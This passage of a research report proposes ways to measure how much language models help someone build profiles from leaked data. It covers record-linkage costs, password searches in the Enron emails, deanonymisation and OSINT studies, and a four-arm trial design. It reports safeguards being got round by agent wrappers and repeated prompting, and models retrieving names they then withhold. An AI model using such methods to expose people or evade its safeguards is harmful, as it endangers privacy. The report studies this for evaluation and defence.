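The cost therefore depends heavily on how many pairs reach the model. If each comparison cost a hundredth of a cent, for example, comparing every pair in the two files from the start of this section would cost $1 billion. Comparing only the pairs left after blocking would cost $100,000. Comparing each of the million people with 60 candidates would cost $6,000, and if classical software first settled all but 5 per cent of the people, using the model for the rest would cost $300.

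Leaving only the doubtful cases to a model resembles Fellegi and Sunter's original plan, with the model replacing the human checker. Some evidence suggests this could work. Dasanaike had an AI agent check 100 matches between names in different languages by searching the web. The agent reached no verdict on about a third, but more than 90% of its verdicts were right, and the check cost a few dollars at most.

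A fair test would give the same stand-in corpus to classical software, a language model, and software that passes doubtful pairs of records to a model. It would include people with no true match, use at least three pool sizes, and set each method's threshold on separate data. For each method, the testers would report precision, recall, and the cost per correct link, including staff time.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the result for the clinic. The worked example of 1,000 patients assumed that without AI the thief would link each patient's records by hand for $35, compared with $1.20 using AI. If classical software could also do it for $1.20, her total cost without AI would be $16,980, not $47,400. The saving due to AI would then fall from $43,950 to $13,530, so more than two-thirds of the saving that the example credited to AI could be achieved with classical software. She would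 still lose money without AI, because she expects to collect only $5,000 and would have to clean the files and choose her victims by hand.

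## Testing what a model can learn from free text and open sources

The third file in the clinic example is the employer's email archive. Linkage software can do very little with it, because emails have no column recording where the sender really was that morning. Older programs could search the text for words and patterns, but a language model can read it, so AI should add more to the harm here than it does with tables of names and addresses. Researchers have tested this on email archives, anonymous writing and what the public web reveals about named people.

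### Finding secrets in an email archive

The test that most resembles a real leak uses the Enron archive, the emails that 150 of the company's employees sent or received. Carlini and colleagues searched the emails for passwords, using language models and a standard data-loss-prevention tool, which companies use to stop sensitive data leaving their systems. The tool found slightly more than 300 passwords with a precision just under 70 per cent, while a language model found over 600 with a precision above 95 per cent.

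The model also cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the standard tool. Whether the extra passwords justify the extra cost depends on what a password is worth:

*break-even value = (cost with the model − cost with the standard tool) ÷ extra passwords found*

With these rounded figures, the answer is between $0.20 and $0.33. Carlini and colleagues give $0.40 without showing how they calculated it. For credit card numbers they give $4.48, which implies that the model found only about 13 to 22 more than the standard tool. Both of their values assume that removing false hits costs nothing.

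Those are 2025 prices. Carlini and colleagues reported that the price of a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold every three years. If it has kept falling at those rates, the same search would cost between about $1.65 and $31 in December 2026, and the break-even would be at most 10 cents a password, possibly well under one cent. This is a projection, so a tester should recalculate using prices at the time of the test.

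The break-even figure also counts every password found, including those that no longer work. If only one in ten still opens an account, each working password has to bring in ten times as much to break even. Carlini and colleagues add that people email passwords far less often now than when the Enron emails were written, so the ratio between the two methods is a better guide to a modern archive than the count of 600.

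The model's advantage was much larger outside clean English text. Carlini and colleagues translated 1,000 documents, half of them containing passwords, into other languages. The standard tool did about as well in French or Russian as in English, but in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin it found only 21 passwords, less than a tenth as many. The model's count varied by no more than 6 per cent. They also tested both methods on 83,741 scanned pages about the Kennedy assassination. The model found 708 genuine Social Security numbers and 59 false ones, while ordinary text-recognition software followed by the standard tool found 142. Leaked Bengali documents or poor scans may therefore have been harder to search than leaked English emails, so AI may add more to the harm from them.

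Unlike a password or Social Security number, the accountant's message about the dentist has no recognisable form. To look for secrets of that kind, Carlini and colleagues had a stronger model read each Enron employee's correspondence and describe the people in it. The model correctly inferred from one man's emails that he was having an affair, since he discussed groceries with one woman and secret meetings with another. Only one model could find this reliably, and running it on the whole archive would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee. Carlini and colleagues give no precision or recall, so this one case doesn't show how often a model would miss an affair or wrongly report one.

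The clinic's thief might not need a model for this step. She already has the accountant's name and the date of the appointment, so an ordinary search of the accountant's emails from that morning would find the dentist excuse in seconds. A model helps her more when she doesn't know whose emails to read or what to look for. The baseline for an archive test should therefore include a person with a good search tool, which the Enron experiments lacked.

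### Naming the author of a text

Many leaks contain writing without a reliable name attached, such as forum posts, support tickets and chat logs. Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could identify who wrote such text. It is hard to check the agent's answers for people who are really anonymous, so the researchers used 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and personal web addresses, but kept details such as employers, cities and interests. The agent then searched the web for the person described.

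It correctly named 226 of the 338, or 67 per cent, and 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. Lermen and colleagues also ran it on two small groups of Reddit users and on 33 scientists whose interviews Anthropic had published. The last column of the table divides the $1 to $4 that each attempt cost by the share of correct answers. (The published counts for Hacker News leave one user out.)

| People to identify | Tested | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Fees per correct answer |
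|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | $1.50–$6.00 |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | $1.90–$7.70 |
| Reddit users seeking career advice | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | $4.00–$16.00 |
| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 | $3.70–$14.70 |

Lermen and colleagues suspect that the career-advice group was harder because many of its posts discussed software engineering in general terms, without naming an employer or a project.

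People who advertise their LinkedIn page probably reveal more in their posts than people who are trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may therefore be too high. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still carry over to other people, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about them. Even if they are right, precision would fall. Suppose the agent again named the wrong person for 25 of 338 users, but correctly identified only a tenth of the 338 because they were more careful about what they posted. It would have 34 right answers and 25 wrong ones, a precision of 58 per cent.

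### The four stages

An agent that searches the open web is hard to study, because nobody outside the search company can tell how much of the work the search engine did. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that works on fixed sets of profiles and has four stages:

- Extract: a model condenses a person's posts into a summary of identifying details.
- Search: software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks the candidates whose numbers are closest.
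- Reason: a model reads this shortlist and chooses the likeliest match or none.
- Calibrate: the system gives each match a confidence score and drops those below a threshold, much as linkage software does with match weights.

They tested it by searching for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News users. For comparison, they adapted a well-known method from 2008 that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. Their version compared 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages, and gave more weight to rare ones.

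| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Most of the gain at 99 per cent precision came from having a model read the shortlist. But a few errors could change the exact figure a lot. A recall of 45.1 per cent means 445 correct matches, and 99 per cent precision allows only four mistakes alongside them. With one or two more high-confidence mistakes, the threshold would have to rise, and many correct matches would be lost. In a separate experiment on pool size, the same method had a recall of only 33 per cent at the same precision and with the same number of candidates.

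The comparison also applies the Netflix method to material it was not designed for. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested language models against the original method on actual Netflix ratings, with 1,000 candidates. Given eight slightly altered ratings from one person, the original method found the right record 98.8 per cent of the time and GPT-5 99.0 per cent. With only two ratings, the original method succeeded at most 60 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for GPT-5 and 53 per cent for Claude 4.5. As with the voter records, models add little when the data are orderly and plentiful, but they can add a great deal when there are few clues or the data are not arranged in columns.

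The text has to contain enough clues for a model to link two sets of posts to the same person. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 people who discussed films both in Reddit's main film forum and in smaller ones. They treated each person's two sets of posts as separate users and kept only the film reviews. Recall at 99 per cent precision was 2.8 per cent. At 90 per cent precision, it was 3.1 per cent for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 per cent for those who had mentioned ten or more.

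In another test, they split 5,000 Reddit users' full comment histories into two halves a year apart and mixed the later halves in with others to make 10,000 candidates. The system matched about a third of the users at 99 per cent precision. Two halves of one account are probably more alike than a person's public and secret accounts, so this test has its own bias towards success.

In their abstract for the ICLR conference, as in the original, Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity "no longer holds". That reasonably describes the results for professionals who wrote a lot on Hacker News, but it is too strong for film fans, because the system could not match about 97 per cent of them at the stricter threshold.

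### Larger pools and missing people

The four-stage system had a recall of 68 per cent at 90 per cent precision with 1,000 candidates, and still had 55 per cent with 89,000. Extending the trend, Lermen and colleagues predict a recall of about 45 per cent for a million candidates and 27 per cent for 100 million. Those forecasts should have wide margins of error, given the errors that Rocher and colleagues found in forecasts for pools only ten times larger.

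A thief with several leaks may never have to search a pool that large. If she knows that whoever wrote an unsigned message works for the accountant's employer, she only has to consider its staff, perhaps a few thousand people. A staff list can therefore make other leaks more dangerous even if it contains no secrets.

Most of these tests also leave out people with no match among the candidates, whom some programs linked to strangers in the voter test. Let *s* be the share of people who do have a match. Of those people, the system matches a share *r* correctly and a share *w* to the wrong person. It also gives some match to a share *f* of the people who have none. Then:

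*precision = s × r ÷ (s × r + s × w + (1 − s) × f)*

In an invented example, *r* is 50 per cent, *w* is 3 per cent and *f* is 1 per cent. If all of 10,000 people have a match, the system gives 5,000 right answers and 300 wrong ones, so its precision is 94 per cent. If only 100 of them have a match, it gives 50 right answers and 102 wrong ones, 99 of which are about people who have no match, and its precision falls to 33 per cent.

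Lermen and colleagues report that a simpler version of their system, without the tournament they used to rank matches in the Reddit test, had a recall of at least 9 per cent at 90 per cent precision when only one person in 10,000 had a match. Their sample was too small to establish this. To keep that precision, the system could give false matches to no more than about one in a million unmatched people, and they tested about 5,000 such people. One false match would have pushed the estimated precision below 5 per cent, so there must have been none. But zero errors in 5,000 is compatible with a true error rate as high as one in 1,700, and at that rate fewer than 2 per cent of the matches would be right. A tester who expects matches to be rare needs a very large number of people with no match, which is the easiest kind of test data to collect.

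### Interviews, searches and chats

The interviews in the first table come from a set of 1,250 that Anthropic published in December 2025, in which its AI interviewer asked people how they used AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) took the 125 interviews with scientists, picked out 24 that mentioned published work, and had an AI agent search for the publications. The agent was very confident about seven matches, and Li accepted six of them after checking by hand. Each interview took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Some of the six scientists had described a thesis, which has only one author.

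Li told Anthropic the day after the release. The company replied that participants had agreed to have the transcripts published and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen and colleagues later named nine scientists out of 33, and Ko and colleagues named six. Nobody can fully confirm these results, because the right answers are unknown and the researchers had to judge each match themselves. The success rate also depends on who is counted. Ko and colleagues' six matches are 25 per cent of the 24 scientists who had talked about published work, but about 5 per cent of all 125 scientists. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, went through all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent.

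Wen and Li used synthetic interviews in place of real ones so that they would know who each interview was about. They took 822 people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit and linked to a public web page, and had a model write an interview for each based on those pages. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. The best models correctly named about 48 per cent of the people. Two of them, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, are open models, which a thief can run unmonitored.

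The gap between 48 and 3.4 per cent has at least two explanations. For the real interviews, Wen and Li could count only the matches they could verify, so 3.4 per cent is a minimum. The people in the substitute set also had unusually public lives. Three of the models named between 15 and 28 per cent of them without searching the web, presumably because the models had learned about these people in training. A model would rarely be able to identify a clinic's patients this way.

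Replacing names in the interviews with blanks gave limited protection. In a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify, 85 per cent were still identified by at least one model after the change. A thief who tries only one model would identify fewer.

Ko and colleagues tested an agent on material that more closely resembles the contents of an infostealer log. From about 1.6 million search histories in a set that the internet company AOL released in 2006, they chose 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. The agent identified 10 of the people, but this 25 per cent rate can't be generalised to the other histories because the 40 were not chosen at random. They also selected 30 conversations relevant to privacy from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions, and the agent identified one person. The conversations came from their own group of at most 12 possible users, so they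 could confirm the answer.

Chat logs seem to reveal much more about their writers on some subjects than on others. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) describes an attempt to match anonymous conversations with others by the same person, at a false acceptance rate of 10 per cent. At least one conversation was correctly matched for 50 to 75 per cent of users in one collection and for about 10 per cent in another. A tester should therefore use several kinds of text and report the results for each separately.

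### Profiles from public sources

Once the thief has a name, she can search public sources for more about that person, which is called open-source intelligence (OSINT). In the threat model, OSINT matters mostly for ranking people, because public pages may show who has money or a reputation to protect.

*Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures* (2024) put the cost of extracting one detail from a profile at 0.9 cents with GPT-4, only slightly less than the 1.1 cents it cost with online workers earning about $2 an hour. Those workers only had to copy details from a page in front of them. Later studies found larger savings in finding the right pages, which takes much longer.

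*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of personalised scam emails with 101 participants. An AI tool searched for public information about the participants it had to write to. Its profiles were accurate and useful in 88 per cent of cases, described the right person but held little of use in 8 per cent, and described someone else in 4 per cent. The researchers scored the profiles themselves, without asking the participants. They had also given the tool each person's university and field, which makes it much easier to distinguish that person from others with the same name.

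Doing the same work by hand for four people took 23 minutes of research per person and another 10 minutes to write each email. The tool did both for about four cents. Its emails persuaded 54 per cent of recipients to click, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary spam. An email written by human experts also reached 54 per cent, although everyone in that group received the same message about research jobs. Each group had only about 25 people, so the figures are rough, but they don't show that detailed profiles work better than a well-chosen generic offer, and a tester shouldn't assume that more facts about a victim mean more harm.

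In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared their profiling agent with ordinary chatbots and human experts. Thirty computer scientists agreed to take part. Each search began with a name and an institution, and the researchers checked every resulting fact by hand.

| Who searched | Facts per person | Share correct | Wrong facts per person | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 0 | 18 minutes |
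| GPT-4o with web search | 8 | 71% | 2 | 13 seconds |
| The agent, using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 | 5 minutes |
| The agent, using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 21 | 14 minutes |
| The agent, using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 7 | 21 minutes |

The agent found about nine times as many facts as the chatbot using the same model. Much of the result therefore comes from the software around the model, and a test that uses only a plain chatbot could badly underestimate what a determined person can get from the model. The agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than $3 per person, though it took slightly longer than the experts.

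Chen and colleagues then recruited 30 volunteers with more varied backgrounds. The agent found about 68 facts per person, and the volunteers judged 92 per cent of the facts about themselves correct. For one participant, it combined dated posts from cafés and restaurants in two cities to infer a weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth, none of which appeared in any single post.

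About half of the participants were academics, whose work leaves many public traces, and Chen and colleagues treat their results as a probable upper bound. Accuracy also depends on the kind of fact. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, cites a 2025 system that collected email addresses with 95.9 per cent accuracy and phone numbers with 71.4 per cent. The phone number figure is the relevant one for the clinic's list, whose only key is a phone number.

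### Scoring the answers

These studies are hard to compare because each has its own way of counting. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) notes that even the most comprehensive agent design it reviewed had no reusable benchmark or standard way to score results. The scoring proposed here combines measures from several of the studies.

A natural first measure is correct facts per dollar. The Gemini version of Chen and colleagues' agent produced about 89 correct facts for under $3, or at least 30 per dollar. Assuming an expert's time costs $30 an hour, the human searchers produced 1.7 per dollar. But many of the agent's facts concerned professional achievements and online accounts, which are of little use to a thief. A tester could instead decide in advance which facts matter for the crime, such as a current address or an employer, and count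 only those. A fixed list would also let her measure recall, which is impossible when the agent can report any fact.

The cost should include human checking if the task needs it. Heiding and colleagues took about a minute to look over each AI-written email and profile, even when nothing needed changing. At $30 an hour that is 50 cents, more than ten times the four cents they paid in fees. A model that reliably flags its doubtful answers can save most of this expense. For six of the setups that Wen and Li tested, accepting only answers the model marked as high-confidence raised precision from 18–45 per cent to 89–97 per cent. This works less well for some models. When DeepSeek-V4 Flash had no web search, only 55 per cent of the answers in its highest confidence category were right.

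A test should count wrong facts about the right person separately from naming the wrong person, which here amounts to a false accusation. Suppose an agent achieved the Hacker News results on the clinic's 4,000 patients. It would correctly name 2,680 of them and attach about 300 appointments to the wrong people. A stricter system with 45 per cent recall and 99 per cent precision would correctly name about 1,800 patients and make only 18 such mistakes. The thief may well prefer the first system, since a wrong match does her little harm. But someone she wrongly threatens could suffer, especially if an employer or a spouse believes the claim. A measure of harm should include those 300 people, even though they add nothing to the thief's income.

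Testers also need to separate abstentions from refusals. A model abstains when it can't find a convincing answer, and refuses when it won't do the task. Lermen and colleagues counted the two together for the interviewed scientists, so their 22 missing answers could reflect a lack of clues, effective safeguards or some of each. Refusal rates can also depend on the product, so a rate measured in one product can't be taken as the model's general rate. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused every request as a ready-made research assistant but only 3 per cent when it ran inside their agent.

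The score should show how much safeguards reduce a model's usefulness. In a test with small invented tables, Ko and colleagues asked models to find a particular person's anonymous record, then repeated the test with an instruction to protect privacy. The instruction cut Claude 4.5's success at identifying people from 98 to 3 per cent, but also cut its score for completing its assigned task from 0.99 to 0.45. GPT-5 became almost as safe, and its task score fell by only 0.05. Without the instruction, Claude 4.5 also linked people to records in 70 to 80 per cent of cases where the user had asked only for ordinary data analysis, so a test containing only suspicious requests would miss some of the linking.

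A model can also find a name in its search and then withhold it from its answer. When Wen and Li told models to protect privacy, accuracy on one set of interviews fell from 75 to 22 per cent. But in 37 per cent of the responses that withheld the name, the model had retrieved it during its search. Testers should keep the search records, so that they can score what the model found as well as what it included in its answer.

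## Running the comparison with and without the model

The tests of linking and reading mostly measure how well a model does one part of the thief's work. To find out how much more she would get done with a model, researchers need a randomised trial. They assign people at random to work with or without the model, so that the groups differ only by chance in skill and motivation, and compare what the groups produce.

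Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running studies of what a model adds. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomised comparisons of people with and without a language model. A study of leaked data also needs to compare people who already hold stolen files with people who can search only the public web, because a model may add a great deal for the first group and little for the second.

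### The four arms

The proposed design has four groups, or arms. Participants get either old tools or the new model, and either only public sources or a stand-in corpus, which is a lawful dataset that takes the place of real stolen data. All four groups try to build profiles of the same people. A profile counts as usable only if it names the right person and contains every detail on a list the researchers fixed in advance. The table shows invented results, measured in usable profiles per $1,000 spent.

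| | No corpus | Stand-in corpus | Added by the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tools | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| New model | 6 | 90 | 84 |
| Added by the model | 4 | 80 | 76 |

Without the corpus, the model appears to add only four profiles. With the corpus, it adds 80. The gap between those two figures, 76, is the interaction effect: the extra effect of having both the model and the stockpile, beyond the sum of their separate effects. Epidemiologists do the same calculation when they study how two causes of a disease combine. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* calls the result an interaction contrast:

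*interaction = both − corpus only − model only + neither = 90 − 10 − 6 + 2 = 76*

Some statisticians would halve the interaction and report 38 for the same data. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, trace the theory of factorial designs to the agricultural research of Fisher and Yates. Yates halved the interaction partly so that a trial would estimate it as precisely as the average effect of each factor. A published result should therefore include the formula used to calculate the interaction.

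Medical researchers also use four arms for a different purpose, as Walwyn and colleagues explain. The ISIS-2 trial gave 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks streptokinase, aspirin, both or neither. The researchers assumed that neither drug changed the effect of the other, which let them use every patient to test both drugs. The same analysis here would average the model's two effects, giving a gain of 42 profiles. That average matches neither case, since the model adds 4 profiles for a thief without stolen data and 80 for a thief with some.

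The model's effect looks less dependent on the data when expressed as a ratio than as a number of added profiles. The model triples output without the corpus (from 2 profiles to 6) and increases it ninefold with the corpus (from 10 to 90), so the corpus makes the ratio three times as large. But the number of profiles the model adds becomes 20 times as large, rising from 4 to 80. If the group with both the model and the corpus had produced 30 profiles instead of 90, the model would have tripled output in both cases. A tester who reported only ratios would then conclude that the data made no difference to what the model adds, even though the model would add 20 profiles with the corpus and only 4 without it.

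Each extra profile is another person exposed, so the difference is a better guide to harm than the ratio. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* makes a similar point about public health, noting that guidelines suggest reporting both but that differences are more relevant to prevention. Printing all four results lets readers calculate either one.

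The blame can't be divided neatly between the model and the leak. Together they raise output from 2 profiles to 90, an increase of 88. Removing the model would prevent 80 of those profiles, and removing the corpus would prevent 84. These add up to far more than 88 because 76 profiles need both and are counted twice. A developer who blames the leak and a breached company that blames the model could therefore both be right. Smoking and asbestos combine in this way to cause lung cancer, and *Bayesian estimation of the measurement of interactions in epidemiological studies* points out that reducing either one also reduces the risk attributed to the other.

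A search of published work found no misuse evaluation with all four arms, though one may exist. Three of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed will probably stay unpublished for commercial or security reasons. The closest design the search found was in a study of a harmless task, *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026), which tested an AI agent on a wiki in 960 runs, crossing four ways of organising access to the pages with three sets of tools. All 709 pages kept the same text throughout, so differences in content could not explain the results. The study varied how easily the agent could reach information rather than whether the agent had it, but it shows that crossing data access with tools is practical.

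### Who takes part and what they may use

Researchers can't recruit real thieves, so they have to use substitutes whose motives differ. The clinic's thief is competent, which makes data analysts or fraud investigators better substitutes than students. Skill can change how much AI helps. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), 157 people attempted hacking tasks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for people with technical backgrounds, although the estimates were generally not statistically significant. A trial designed to test whether AI brings in new thieves as well as helping existing ones should recruit both novices and skilled people and analyse their results separately.

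In a small trial, chance can put most of the skilled people in one arm. To address this, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a trial of authorised hacking, sorted 40 participants into 20 pairs with similar experience and randomly gave one member of each pair a model. A four-arm trial could use matched groups of four. Participants also need to know how to use AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave all 153 novices four hours of training before assigning them to AI or to the internet alone, so the training could not explain any difference between the groups.

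Paying a bonus for each usable profile would make participants behave more like thieves. It would also give participants assigned to the old tools a reason to use AI secretly. A fixed hourly wage removes that reason, but participants may then work less hard than a thief who keeps the proceeds. Bonuses are probably worth the risk if participants work in a supervised room on computers that block AI.

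The choice of baseline matters even more. Suppose someone with $1,000 and the corpus can build 10 profiles with 2021 tools, 60 with today's free models, 75 with the developer's previous model and 90 with the new one. (These figures are also invented.) The new model then adds 80 profiles compared with the 2021 tools, 30 compared with the free models and 15 compared with the previous model. A bank planning for fraud needs the first comparison, and a developer deciding on a release needs the second. The third shows only what has changed since the last release.

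The main trial should use 2021 tools as its baseline, including good linkage and search software, because OpenAI's criteria use that year and the comparison captures the whole effect of AI. Researchers could answer the release question by adding an arm with the corpus and today's free models. But 2021 conditions are difficult to recreate. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, mentions a control group limited to "2023 level online resources" and warns that AI now reaches such groups through search engines and AI-written web pages. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, which keeps out chatbots but not web pages that a chatbot wrote.

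### Time, money and safeguards

Many trials give everyone the same number of hours. That works for hacking contests, but a thief cares about the cost of each profile, which includes fees that a time limit doesn't account for. With a budget of $1,000 and labour priced at $30 an hour, a participant with old tools could work for 33 hours, while one who spent $250 on model fees could work for 25. Researchers should record the time spent learning the tools separately, because a thief with a million records can spread that time over far more profiles than a participant can.

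The budget must also be large enough for the weakest group to produce some profiles. At two profiles per $1,000, a participant with $250 would produce half a profile on average. If successes occur at random, about 61 per cent of the group would produce none, and the ratio between groups would depend on a few lucky people.

Safeguards can be on or off, depending on what the trial is meant to estimate. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. This shows what a person could do with the model if its safeguards failed, or with an equally capable open model. Leaving safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer could get. Half of the AI users in Aguirre and colleagues' trial met refusals, and 40 per cent of those needed at least three follow-ups, which slowed them down. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang,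 Knight and colleagues, 2026), 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting the information despite safeguards.

For leaked data, the best plan is to measure capability with the model's safeguards off, then turn them on and repeat the arm that has both the model and the corpus. The second result may be too high if the model recognises that the corpus is invented and helps more readily than it would with stolen files.

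### People or agents

An AI agent can do much of this work alone and costs far less than a participant. Whether it does better than a person with a model depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often beat novices using models, so the novices were getting less from the models than they could have. Yu and colleagues found the reverse. Their agent used the same model as the participants but failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine, while access to the model helped more participants gain one. The highest individual score still went to someone working without a model.

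Agents are also improving faster than researchers can run trials. Aguirre and colleagues' participants used 2025 models and almost never completed the harder attacks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents available in April 2026 solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with little guidance and no prompts that required hacking knowledge. By the time the human trial came out, its results badly understated what a novice could do.

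Agents can fill all four arms if the baseline is the previous model, but not if it is 2021 tools, because an agent without a model is only ordinary software. A tester could therefore run agents through the tasks first, to check the difficulty and get an early estimate, and then use people for the comparison with old tools. Each run needs a clean copy of the files. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using progress that another had left on the target system.

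### How many people

The number of participants depends on the size of the effect that the researchers want to detect. Suppose that 20 per cent of people with old tools and the corpus reach some target, such as 20 usable profiles, and that 40 per cent reach it with the model. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each arm needs *n* people:

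*n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here *p₁* is 0.2, *p₂* is 0.4 and *p̄* is their average, 0.3. This gives 82 people per arm, or 328 across all four arms. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 people in total. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5 per cent for new causal claims, which would raise the figure to 139 per arm.

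Those numbers are enough to compare two arms, but the interaction is harder to detect because its estimate combines the uncertainty from all four. If the model raises success from 10 to 15 per cent without the corpus and by 20 points with it, the interaction is the difference between those gains, or 15 points. Detecting it with the same 80 per cent chance takes about 216 people per arm, or 864 in total. At $1,000 each, the participants' budgets alone would come to $864,000.

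Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that an interaction has twice the standard error of an average effect, so a trial needs 16 times as many people to detect an interaction half as large as the average effect. If the interaction is twice as large, the same number of people is enough. In the example with 90 profiles, the interaction is 1.8 times the model's average effect, so detecting it would take only about 1.2 times as many people. This assumes results vary equally in every arm, which is unlikely when one arm averages 2 profiles and another 90. The interaction in this example is also deliberately large, so researchers should plan for a smaller one.

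A poor guess about success rates can leave even a large trial inconclusive. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete a sequence of laboratory tasks, close to the 20 and 40 per cent above. The actual figures were 6.6 per cent (five people) and 5.2 per cent (four people). With so few successes, the trial could not rule out either a large benefit or a large disadvantage from AI on its main measure.

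The trial was still informative because the researchers had recorded intermediate steps. The AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of 22 steps, and in a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the estimated gain was about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A leaked-data trial should likewise record how many files each participant cleaned, how many records they linked correctly and how well they ranked the people, as well as the number of finished profiles.

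*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies shouldn't seek statistical power. It recommends detailed descriptions of how AI changes people's behaviour, since regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Such descriptions would help explain why a model made a thief faster. But estimating losses requires a number and its margin of error, which a description of a dozen people can't provide.

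METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, considers skilled staff scarcer than funding. It reports that Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that testing another model costs little once the participants are there. Researchers can also recruit fewer participants by having each person work on some targets with the model and some without it. However, people who start with the model may learn methods that help them later when they work without it, which would make the model look less useful than it is.

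### What to use in place of stolen data

The corpus has to be realistic enough to pose the same kind of difficulty as a real leak, and the model must not already know its contents. Researchers have three main options.

| Stand-in corpus | Realism | Memorisation by the model | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic people | Only as messy as its designers make it; no traces on the real web | None, if the records are new and unpublished | No real person to expose |
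| Consenting volunteers | Real records and real web traces, but few people, and unusual ones | Possible for people with public lives | Participants consent, but their relatives and correspondents may not have |
| Long-public archives | Real clutter and real secrets, but old, and often without an answer key | Likely | The people in them never agreed |

Researchers can imitate the clinic example most closely by using synthetic people. They could invent all three files, with a hidden answer key and realistic rates of duplicates, shared phones and changed surnames. Companies that lawfully hold breach data could help by publishing how often these problems occur, without releasing any records.

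Invented people have no presence on the web, so the arms without a corpus would score zero. The researchers would need to build a small artificial web as well. If a language model writes all this material, it may be easier for the model under test to process than real emails, and a person should check a sample for signs that it is machine-written.

If the people being profiled are volunteers, participants can search for them on the real web, and the volunteers can confirm whether a profile is correct. In Europe, volunteers could also use their legal right of access to request their records from shops and other companies, then donate them to the trial. Emails are harder to donate because every message involves someone else. Participants may also investigate people who haven't volunteered. Yu and colleagues found that testing outside the authorised targets increased sharply among people using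 a model, so a trial with real people should log every search and stop any that target anyone other than the volunteers.

Archives such as the Enron emails are inexpensive and contain things that nobody would think to invent. But the Enron emails have been public for more than 20 years, and models have very likely been trained on parts of them. In the four-arm design, a model that has memorized parts of the corpus can use them even in the arm where it isn't given the files. If this raised that arm from 6 profiles to 30, the interaction would fall from 76 to 52, and the danger of new leaks would look smaller than it is. Researchers can check for this by asking the model about people in the corpus without giving it the files or web access.

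Using an archive can be unethical even if it is old and legal to use. *Ethical and Privacy Considerations with Location Based Data Research* (2024) cites a review of 117 papers, mostly on security and privacy, in which almost two-thirds had no ethics section. The paper found much the same in studies that used legally obtained location records. The main trial is probably best run on a synthetic corpus, with a smaller group of volunteers to check whether the results hold for real people.

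### Whether to use the stolen data itself

Stolen files would be more realistic than any of these, and researchers in other fields have used them. In ETH News' *We have to ask ourselves what to do with hacked data*, the bioethicist Marcello Ienca says scientists may generally analyse hacked data posted online if they had no part in the hack. Downloading it is less clearly legal, because some jurisdictions could treat the copy as stolen property, though Ienca knew of no scientist who had faced charges. Data-protection law may also require a legal basis for using the records. *Anatomy of a High-Profile Data Breach* (2023), which emailed breach victims to invite them to a survey, discusses relying on the public interest as that basis, partly because there was no other way to reach enough victims. A research team would need advice on the law where it works.

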